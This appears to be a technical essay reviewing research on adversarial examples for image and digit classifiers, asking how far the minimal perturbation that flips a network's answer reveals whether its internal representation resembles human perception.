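A network can keep the same answer even after very large changes to an image. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) changed small colour photographs by at least a set distance while keeping the network's answer correct. At the largest L2 distance, about 16, the network was still right every time, while the five people in a pilot study recognised only 8% of the images and usually answered that they couldn't tell. An adversarially trained network was just as easy to keep at its original answer. People could probably still read most of the altered digits, since a second network recognised 94% of them after the largest changes. The altered photographs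 aren't invariance-based examples under Tramèr and colleagues' definition, which requires people to see a new class rather than nothing recognisable.

### Upper bounds on the human minimum

When people relabel an edited image, the size of the edit is an upper bound on the smallest edit that would make them relabel it. For example, if they call an 8 a 3 after an edit to 25 pixels, the bound is 25 under L0 and, with pixel values between 0 and 1, √25 = 5 under L2.

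People relabelled 26% of the hand-edited images when each pixel could change by at most 0.3, and 88% when the limit was 0.4. For many digits, the human minimum under L-infinity, meaning the smallest change that alters a person's answer, therefore probably lies between those values. Reaching the easiest wrong digit on Carlini and Wagner's standard network took an average change of 0.13, which would be roughly 0.3 to 0.4 times the human minimum. Under L0, it took 8.5 pixels, about a third of the 25.9 that changed people's answers. The true human minimum may be smaller, which would raise these ratios. For similar digits, a standard network's distances may therefore be a few times too short, rather than hundreds of times.

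Tramèr and colleagues published their images with people's answers, so a tester could begin with those. For each relabelled image, the tester would search for the smallest change to the same original that makes the network choose the digit people saw. If the network's true minimum is 10 pixels and people saw the new digit after a change of 25, the ratio of the network's minimum to people's is at least 0.4. If a certificate shows that the network needs more than 25, the ratio is above 1. The tester could then undo parts of the edit and ask new viewers whether they still see the new digit, to check if a smaller change is enough.

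These images mostly cover similar digits, because the L0 method picks the closest digit and the L-infinity method pairs 1 only with 7 or 4. To get a bound for 1 and 6, the tester would have to allow only 6s in the second step. Finding the closest copy took minutes per image, which is manageable for a few hundred images.

### Distances learned from human judgements

SSIM, the similarity index used in the photograph studies, is a hand-designed alternative to a norm. It is meant to imitate vision by comparing the brightness, contrast and structure of two images, but it has some of the same faults as a norm. Sharif and colleagues found a score of only 0.36 out of 1 between an image of a horse and the same image slightly rotated and shifted, but 0.95 between two portraits with different faces.

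LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) learns its distance from people's choices. It feeds both images through a network trained to classify photographs and compares the activations:

$$d(x,x_0)=\sum_l \frac{1}{N_l}\sum_p \big\|a_l\odot(\hat y^{\,l}_p-\hat y^{\,l}_{0,p})\big\|_2^2$$

Here ŷ stands for the rescaled activations at position p in layer l, N is the number of positions in that layer, and a holds one weight per channel, or type of feature. To set the weights, people were shown an image with two distorted versions and asked which version was closer to it. The weights were then adjusted so that the distance matched their choices as often as possible. LPIPS agrees with human judgments more often than L2 or SSIM does. Since many features respond to a whole neighbourhood of pixels, it should penalise small shifts less.

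But LPIPS relies on the kind of network that the digit test is meant to examine. appliedAI, a German AI organisation, tested whether this matters. It altered photographs to fool the network VGG-16, then made a control set by adding each change to a different photograph. The two sets looked similar, but the network misclassified 99% of the first and only 7% of the second. LPIPS built on VGG-16 gave clearly larger distances for the first set, so the attack had distorted the measure as well as the classifier. When LPIPS used a different network, this difference between the sets nearly vanished for one attack but remained for attacks of another type. appliedAI concluded that surveys of people are still necessary.

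More robust distances now exist. Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, tested DreamSim, a successor to LPIPS that combines three networks. On one collection of images, DreamSim matched people's choices 96.2% of the time, but only 0.5% of the time after an attack changed each colour value by up to 4 steps out of 255. Under the same attack, agreement fell only from 95.0% to 87.2% for a distance based on an adversarially trained version of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images. Before any tuning on people's choices, adversarial training also improved CLIP's agreement with people on unaltered images, from 87.2% to 92.3%.

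This improvement suggests that some adversarial training brings a network's measure of similarity closer to people's. However, on the collection used to tune LPIPS, which contains 64-by-64-pixel patches of real photographs, the attack still cut the tuned robust distance's score from 74.7% to 29.2%. A tester who wanted to use such a distance for digits would first have to compare it with people's judgements of digits, and could just as easily ask those people what the altered images show.

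### Putting a person in the search

*Perception-in-the-Loop Adversarial Examples* (Salamati, Soudjani and Majumdar, 2019) uses a person's choices instead of a numerical measure of how different two images look. Its search produces a batch of altered images and hides any that the network still classifies correctly. The person picks the ones that look most like the original, and the search generates the next batch around those.

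In a first test of whether people make similar picks, twenty people chose the five images closest to each of ten traffic signs and small photographs, from up to 20 options. On average, a person's picks differed from the group's by 0.73 of a choice, while picks based on the L1 norm differed by 1.18. People therefore agreed with one another more than with the norm, but the difference was less than half a choice out of five.

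The search also found readable digits that fooled networks trained for L-infinity robustness, with success rates from 47% to 83% depending on the training limit. Under the settings for that experiment, each round required picking 120 of 240 images. It seems unlikely that anyone did this by eye, so people may have judged only the finished digits.

With smaller batches, a full search for one image took 180 rounds of picking. At that rate, the 9,000 searches in the protocol for ranking digit pairs would need 1.62 million rounds. The method also gives no perturbation size to compare between networks. It could still be useful for a few dissimilar pairs where the norms disagree, if other people then name the digits.

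### Starting from what people can't tell apart

Kamberov's *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025) defines Doppelgängers as pairs of images that an observer can't tell apart in a given situation. A classifier that gives two Doppelgängers different labels has made an error, whichever norm is used to measure the distance between them.

Being indistinguishable doesn't carry over from one pair to the next. A person may be unable to tell image A from B, or B from C, and still see that A and C differ. Kamberov uses such chains to define a distance. If n is the smallest number of indistinguishable steps that lead from x to y, the distance is

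$$d_w(x,y)=\frac{n}{1+n}$$

and it is 1 if no chain connects them. Suppose that people can't tell two brightness levels apart when the higher is less than 10% above the lower. Doubling the brightness then takes eight steps, because 1.1⁷ is 1.95 and 1.1⁸ is 2.14, and the distance is 8/9.

A chain of images can turn a 1 into a 6 through changes of grey too slight to see. Every classifier that labels the first image a 1 and the last a 6 must change its answer between two neighbouring images that nobody can tell apart. Kamberov calls a classification problem well defined only if some classifier avoids this, so reading digits isn't well defined in his sense. A person forced to name every image in the chain would also switch between two such images. The existence of these errors therefore can't distinguish human-like networks from others, but how far they occur from the point where people switch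 can.

Kamberov's definition of Doppelgängers is also stricter than the digit test requires. Someone comparing the shifted 5 with the original would probably notice the shift, so the two aren't Doppelgängers, even though both are obviously 5s. The number of steps in a chain of Doppelgängers could replace the norm as a measure of size, since each step is by definition too small to see. Kamberov develops the theory but doesn't measure any chains between digits. A tester could measure only particular chains, such as a gradual blend from a 1 to a 6, and a shorter one might always exist, so the count would be another upper bound.

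## What the size of a change says about the internal representation

The digit test records only a network's answers, not the activations that make up its representation. The last layer connects the two. It scores each digit with a weighted sum of the activations g(x) in the layer before, plus a constant. Suppose the score for 1 exceeds the score for 6 by G, and w₁ and w₆ are the weights for the two digits. A change r that makes the network answer 6 must then move the activations by at least:

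$$\|g(x+r)-g(x)\|_2\;\ge\;\frac{G}{\|w_6-w_1\|_2}$$

If G is 12 and the weight difference has length 2, the activations move by at least 6. Whether that is far depends on the typical distance between the network's activations for ordinary 1s and 6s. If that distance is 8, a change that people hardly notice has moved the activations by most of it, so the representation is very unstable. If it is 60, the activations may have moved only a tenth of the way. They may still look like those of a 1, and the error may come mostly from the weights of the last layer. The size of r can be the same in both cases.

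A large minimal perturbation is even weaker evidence about the internal representation. Two networks can give the same answer to every image even if only one of them encodes a grey haze in the background, as long as that network's last layer gives the haze no weight. Conclusions about the representation therefore require either an explanation of why small changes alter the answer or a direct look at the activations.

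### Patterns that predict the label

Small changes may work because networks learn patterns that really do predict the label but that people don't use. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. A useful feature is also robust if the average stays positive after an attacker makes the worst allowed change δ to each image:

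$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\; y\cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]>0$$

Suppose y·f(x) averages 0.3 and an allowed change to the input can lower that average by 0.5. The worst-case average is then −0.2, so the feature is useful but non-robust, and an attacker can make the feature indicate the wrong class.

To find out whether networks rely on such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran a relabelling experiment on the small colour photographs of CIFAR-10:

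1. Train a standard network on the photographs.
2. Alter each training photograph slightly, so that the network assigns it to a chosen wrong class while people still see the original one.
3. Give the photograph the wrong class as its new label. To a person, the whole training set now looks mislabelled.
4. Train a second network on this set and test it on ordinary photographs with their correct labels.

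With wrong classes chosen at random, the second network got 63.3% of the test photographs right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. The small changes must have carried information that also applies to unaltered photographs.

A small change can also slightly strengthen a visible feature, and a network could learn from that. To rule this out, the researchers ran a stricter version in which every photograph of one class got the same wrong label. If all the dogs are labelled "cat", a network that relies on visible shape will call ordinary dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The second network still got 43.7% right.

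They also use two classes whose images form Gaussian clouds to explain why ordinary training would favour such patterns. Suppose the class averages differ by 3 in the ink of a loop, with a standard deviation of 1, and by 0.05 in a faint background pattern, with a standard deviation of 0.01. The pattern separates the classes by five standard deviations and the loop by three, so the most accurate classifier will rely more on the pattern, even though a change of 0.05 can reverse it. In this setting, adversarial training has much the same effect as adding spread in every direction. The added spread is small compared with the difference in the loop but large compared with the difference in the pattern.

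If this explanation holds for digits, then when a small change is enough to make a network classify a 1 as a 6, the network's activations encode something true about 6s that people ignore. The explanation also accounts for why attacks transfer between networks, since networks trained on similar images should pick up similar patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the relabelled photographs and found that the designs that learned most from them were also fooled most often by transferred attacks.

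The relabelling results come from photographs. The experiment would be harder to interpret with digits, because fooling a digit network takes a more visible change, and some of the added ink may form part of a real stroke. People who had to guess the network's answer for altered digits did slightly better than chance, so a second network might learn from the same visible traces.

### Accidents of one network

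A network can also have weak spots that have nothing to do with any useful pattern. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built such cases for CIFAR-10. He trained a target network f and ten more networks of the same design from different random starting weights. He then searched for a change that would make f give the wrong answer t while the other ten kept the correct answer y, by minimising:

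$$L(f,\,x',\,t)+\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10}L(f_i,\,x',\,y)$$

L is the loss for a given answer, and x′ is the altered image. He measured transfer by testing the results on a newly trained network that was not used in the search.

| Search | Fools the target network | Fools a new network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, L-infinity | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Ordinary, L2 | 99.9% | 82.5% |
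| Nakkiran's, L2 | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Nakkiran repeated the stricter relabelling experiment with his L-infinity changes, and the second network classified only 2.5% of the ordinary photographs correctly. It had learned to attach the wrong labels to the visible shapes, as a person would have. These changes therefore contained almost no information useful for classifying new photographs.

He also built a problem that, he argues, has no non-robust features. The images are entirely black or entirely white apart from slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale from −1 for black to 1 for white, a simple classifier can withstand changes of up to 0.9 per pixel. But when a network was trained until it fitted nearly all the labels, including the wrong ones, changes of 0.01 flipped its answer on almost every test image. A network trained for only one pass through the training set was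 robust. Nakkiran suspects that fitting the wrong labels makes the network's output change very steeply. This effect should be weaker on MNIST, where few labels seem to be wrong.

Ilyas and his co-authors accepted these results. In their reply, *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019), they wrote that they had never meant to claim that useful features cause every adversarial example, only that fixing accidental faults won't remove them all. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) distinguishes altered images that directly use non-robust features from those that don't, which it calls "adversarial bugs".

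A perturbation that exploits an accidental defect is much weaker evidence of how a network represents ordinary digits than one that exploits a useful pattern. The network's activations could mostly encode loops and strokes and still have a defect near one particular 1. The minimal perturbation is the smallest change that makes the network classify that 1 as a 6, whether it exploits a useful pattern or a defect, so its size can't show which.

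### The two-network experiment

A LessWrong forum commenter's bet about two networks amounts to an experiment that could separate useful patterns from accidents. One network is the reference, and an attack must fool the other, the target, without changing the answer that the reference or people give. This restriction should block most attacks if the target's errors all come from useful patterns that both networks learned, but many attacks should still succeed if the target also has weak spots of its own.

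Nakkiran's search is in effect this experiment with ten reference networks instead of one. It succeeded on nearly every photograph, so the commenter would win the bet there. Nakkiran didn't ask people what they saw, but he limited the L-infinity changes to 8 steps out of 255. Useful patterns still matter, since the ordinary search found changes that often transferred. The target network evidently had both kinds of weakness within the same small distance.

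We would learn more about digits from the experiment if it measured the size of each change. Suppose the smallest change that makes the target network classify a 1 as a 6 has size 1.5, and the smallest that does so while the reference network still classifies the image as a 1 has size 1.7. The target then has weaknesses that the reference doesn't share, and exploiting them takes a change only slightly larger than the minimum. If the second size is 4 instead, most of the target's fragility comes from patterns that the reference has also learned.

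Holding only the reference's answer fixed is crude, though. A reference that still answers 1 may be responding to the same pattern but need more of it to change its answer, as seemed to happen in the transfer experiments of Szegedy and colleagues. It would be safer to require that the reference's score for 6 doesn't rise relative to its score for 1.

### Geometry

The third explanation needs no particular feature or defect. In a space with many dimensions, even a very small set of errors can be close to almost every point. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, proved this for their two concentric spheres. For a classifier with accuracy p on the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance d from a random point to the nearest error is at most roughly:

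$$d\approx\frac{\Phi^{-1}(p)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Φ⁻¹(p) is the value, in standard deviations from the mean, below which a share p of a normal distribution lies. With 500 dimensions and an error rate of 1%, the limit is 2.33/√500, or about 0.10. Cutting the error rate to one in ten million raises the limit only to about 0.23. One of the networks made no errors on 20 million random points, yet the average distance to an error on the inner sphere was 0.18. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

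The limit is the same for every classifier, regardless of its internal representation. If digits behaved like the spheres, a small minimal perturbation would show only that the network makes some errors, which was already known.

But Gilmer and colleagues showed that MNIST digits don't behave like the spheres. An ordinary convolutional network misclassified 0.7% of the images, and the average L2 distance to an error was 1.3. They then constructed an imaginary set of errors that covers 1% of the images but is 6.59 away on average. This was possible because MNIST images vary a great deal in a few directions and very little in most others, while points on a sphere vary equally in all directions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) similarly warns about applying the sphere result to real images.

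Geometry therefore allows a digit network with that error rate to withstand changes about five times as large, so something about the network or its training must explain why such small changes fool it.

A classifier for the spheres in 2,000 dimensions can ignore 62% of the coordinates and still have an estimated error rate of only 10⁻¹⁴. Likewise, a network with 99% accuracy on digits could be missing much of what people see in them.

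### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues also blame high dimension, but they mean the dimension of the set of images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold. In most of their experiments, it contains every image to which the network gives that class a probability above 0.9, including images in which a person would recognize nothing.

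The search for an image in the "cat" set starts from random noise, with every colour value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each step adjusts the image in the direction that most increases the log-probability of "cat", then resets any value outside that range to the nearest limit. The search stops when the probability of "cat" passes 0.9. Repeating the search up to a million times, each from new noise, gives a sample of the set.

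They measure the dimension of the cloud in two ways. The participation ratio uses the variances λ of the cloud along its principal directions:

$$d_{PR}=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2}$$

Three equal variances give a ratio of 3. Variances of 8, 1 and 1 give 100/66, or about 1.5, because most of the variation lies in one direction.

The second measure compares each image's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours in the cloud. In d dimensions, the chance that the second neighbour is more than μ times as far away as the first is μ⁻ᵈ. For μ = 1.5, that is 44% in two dimensions and 0.03% in twenty. This method underestimates the number of dimensions when it is high, unless the cloud contains very many images, so the table gives the participation ratio instead.

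| Network | Colour values per image | Photographs of one class | Network's set for one class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 3,060 |
| Most robust, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 10 | about 250 |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | 10 to 11 | about 2,650 |
| Standard, ImageNet | 150,528 | about 20 | over 130,000 |

Salvatore and colleagues call the gap exponential misalignment because volume typically grows exponentially with dimension. A network classifies exponentially many images as cats that no person would call cats. With full-size images, the set of images that CLIP matched to a string of gibberish had about the same dimension as the sets it matched to real descriptions such as "a photo of a bedroom".

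To connect dimension with adversarial examples, they model the set as an ellipsoid with d dimensions in a space with D. The expected squared distance from a random image to the ellipsoid is about:

$$\frac{D-d}{6}+\max\Big\{0,\ \sqrt{d/6}-R\Big\}^2$$

R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. When D is 3,072, the first term falls from 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060. In the simulation, the whole squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50, so the distance falls from about 22 to 7. The model correctly predicts that the distance falls as d grows, but the distances it predicts are too large. A change of 8 steps out of 255 in every colour value, the usual limit on CIFAR-10, has an L2 size of only about 1.7.

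The model predicts that robust networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and that these sets should lie further from a random image. Both predictions held across 18 CIFAR-10 networks. The squared distance from noise was about 600 for the lowest-dimensional sets and fell towards zero for the highest-dimensional ones. Adversarial examples start from photographs, not noise, so the researchers repeated the measurement from photographs for one class, trucks. The distances were slightly shorter but closely followed those from noise.

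The link between dimension and distance is weaker evidence than it looks, because the search starts from noise. A cloud of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,072. If the network classifies an image as "cat" after only a tiny change, the finished images are still nearly pure noise, and their participation ratio stays close to 3,072. A short distance therefore almost automatically produces a high measured dimension. The link with accuracy under attack is better evidence, because other researchers had measured that accuracy separately.

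Photographs also don't cover everything people would call a cat, such as drawings of cats and cats behind a layer of speckle.

The sampled images are perhaps more persuasive than the dimensions. Nearly all of them looked like noise. The exceptions all came from the most robust networks, in classes whose sets had unusually low dimensions. In the network that withstood 71% of attacks, the recognisable samples included a horse, a dog and a deer, from sets with participation ratios of 140, 133 and 80. A network that withstood 43% of attacks produced nothing recognisable, so its considerable robustness had not made its representation visibly more human-like.

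Salvatore and colleagues didn't test digits, but their method should work on them. The sets for analysis by synthesis may well have much lower dimensions than those for a standard digit network, since analysis by synthesis gave no confident answers to unrecognisable images. The method covers far more images than the digit test does, but it defines each set by the network's answers, so it doesn't examine the activations either.

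### Images with matching activations

If a network represents images as people do, two images with the same activations should look alike. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues tested this with photographs in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?* (2021). They started from random noise and adjusted it until its activations in the last hidden layer nearly matched those of a target photograph. They showed people the result and asked whether it looked more like the photograph or the original noise.

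With standard CIFAR-10 networks, people chose the photograph between 0.2% and 10% of the time. The network had almost the same activations for a photograph and for something that people took for noise. The results for adversarially trained networks varied much more:

| Adversarially trained network | Accuracy under attack | People chose the photograph |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 52.9% | 98.7% |
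| ResNet18 | 50.9% | 96.0% |
| InceptionV3 | 51.0% | 82.0% |
| VGG16 | 48.4% | 38.8% |

The four networks are almost equally robust, but people agreed with VGG16 far less often than with the other three. This is a serious problem for inferring a network's representation from the size of a perturbation. The VGG16 design doesn't always produce this gap, however, since an adversarially trained VGG16 scored 95.5% on ImageNet photographs.

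The result also depends on the search. When Nanda and colleagues rewarded the search for producing smooth, natural-looking images, every CIFAR-10 network seemed more human-like. When they rewarded it for moving away from the target photograph's appearance, the scores on CIFAR-10 fell to 3% or less, even for the robust networks. Those scores may be too low, because they were measured with LPIPS, the learned distance that the search was designed to increase. They still suggest that a network can score well under the plain search and yet have matching activations for very different images.

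In a similar experiment, Ilyas and colleagues altered one photograph to match the activations of another. With a standard network, the result still tended to look like the starting photograph.

An experimenter could do the same with digits by adjusting a 6 until its activations in one layer match those of a 1. If people still see a 6, that layer doesn't represent a difference that is obvious to them. The minimal perturbation can't reveal this, because it measures how strongly a network reacts to changes that people ignore. Invariance-based examples show that a network's answers miss differences people see, but matching activations locates the failure in a particular layer.

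### Layers and brain scans

*Dissociable neural representations of adversarially perturbed images in convolutional neural networks* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2018) directly compared human brain activity with activations in AlexNet, an early photograph classifier with eight layers. The study used 40 photographs that AlexNet classified with over 99% confidence, and two more images made from each. One was an altered copy that people still recognised but AlexNet misclassified. The other looked like noise to people, but AlexNet put it in the same class as the photograph. Three people viewed all 120 images in a brain scanner.

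Brain activity and network activity aren't directly comparable, so the researchers compared patterns of similarity. They calculated how different the responses were for each of the 780 possible pairs of the 40 photographs. They did the same for the 40 altered copies and the 40 noise images, then checked which set of differences was more like the photographs' set. They repeated this for every visual area they had mapped and every layer of AlexNet.

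In people's early visual areas, the altered copies resembled the photographs more than the noise images did, which largely matched what people see. In AlexNet, the pattern of similarity matched the network's answers only in the output layer, where the noise images resembled the photographs more than the altered copies did.

Those layers may still have contained the information. AlexNet computes its output from the last hidden layer, so that layer's activity must have differed between the classes. The difference may have been a small part of the activity that a comparison of overall similarity would miss, as in the earlier example, where the activations move only a tenth of the way from a 1 to a 6 and the last layer still outputs 6. The study tested only one old network and three people, one of whom was an author.

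Stanislav Fort has reported something similar for newer photograph classifiers. When an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the features in its intermediate layers are still mostly those of a dog. He used this to build a defence in which several layers contribute to the classification, so an attacker has to fool them at the same time.

For digits, an experimenter could train a simple classifier on the activations of each layer and run it on a perturbed 1 that the full network classifies as a 6. If the classifiers on the early layers still output 1, the error arises later. But the original attack targeted the network's final output, and the early layers might be just as easy to fool if attacked directly. A fair comparison would search separately for the smallest change that fools each layer's classifier.

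### Do robustness and human-likeness go together?

If small perturbations reveal a representation unlike people's, networks that only larger perturbations can fool should also do better on other measures of human-likeness. Hoak, Li and McDaniel (2025), in *Alignment and Adversarial Robustness*, tested this on 118 photograph classifiers using scores from Brain-Score, a collection of 106 benchmarks. Some benchmarks compare a network's activations with recordings from the visual cortex of primates, some compare its behaviour with people's, and others measure performance on tasks such as recognising low-contrast images. They then attacked each network with changes of up to 1 step out of 255.

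Average similarity to the neural recordings explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy under attack (a correlation of about 0.36). Average similarity to people's behaviour explained 7.1% for the smallest changes and was not significantly related to accuracy for the larger ones. Many individual behavioural benchmarks correlated negatively with robustness.

A few benchmarks predicted robustness much better. Some measured how well a network's activations match neural responses to textures, and others measured how often a network classifies by shape when an image combines the shape of one object with the texture of another. Hoak and colleagues say all of these measure selectivity for texture, but a high score on the second group means the network relies on shape. A link between relying on shape and robustness would fit the idea that robust networks see more like people do, though a search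 through 106 benchmarks will turn up some strong correlations by chance.

In *Adversarial Alignment*, Linsley, Feng and colleagues (2023) examined both the size and the location of the changes. For each of 283 networks, they searched for the smallest L2 change to a photograph that altered the network's answer. They then measured how well the change's location matched a map of the parts people find important for recognising the object, such as an animal's face or a car's wheels.

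More accurate networks took larger changes to fool (a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and size), but those changes matched people's maps less well (a correlation of −0.53 between accuracy and match). The most accurate network was about as hard to fool as networks trained for robustness, yet its changes had a slightly negative match with the maps, at −0.15, while a less accurate network reached 0.38.

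The sizes may be too large, because each search used only three gradient steps. Such a weak search could also favour some designs over others. Still, the networks that needed the largest changes often weren't the ones whose changes affected what people look at, which looks like the difference between the invented haze and loop networks on a large scale.

Training can improve both measures. Linsley and colleagues used the neural harmonizer, a training method that penalizes a network when the parts of an image that most affect its answer differ from the parts people marked. Fooling a ResNet-50 trained this way took an average change of 14.7, compared with 24.0 for an adversarially trained one, but the harmonized network was 14% more accurate on ordinary photographs. The changes that fooled harmonized networks also matched the parts people marked better than the changes that fooled any other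 network in the study.

Neither set of correlations necessarily holds for digits. Most digit networks have nearly the same accuracy, so there is little variation in accuracy for robustness to correlate with, and a handwritten digit has almost no texture that a network could use instead of shape.

But the maps would be easy to adapt. People could mark the pixels they would ink or erase to turn a particular 1 into a 6, and the experimenter could calculate what share of the network's minimal perturbation falls on those pixels. In the invented example, the haze network would score close to zero and the loop network close to 100%, although the haze network had the better ratio.
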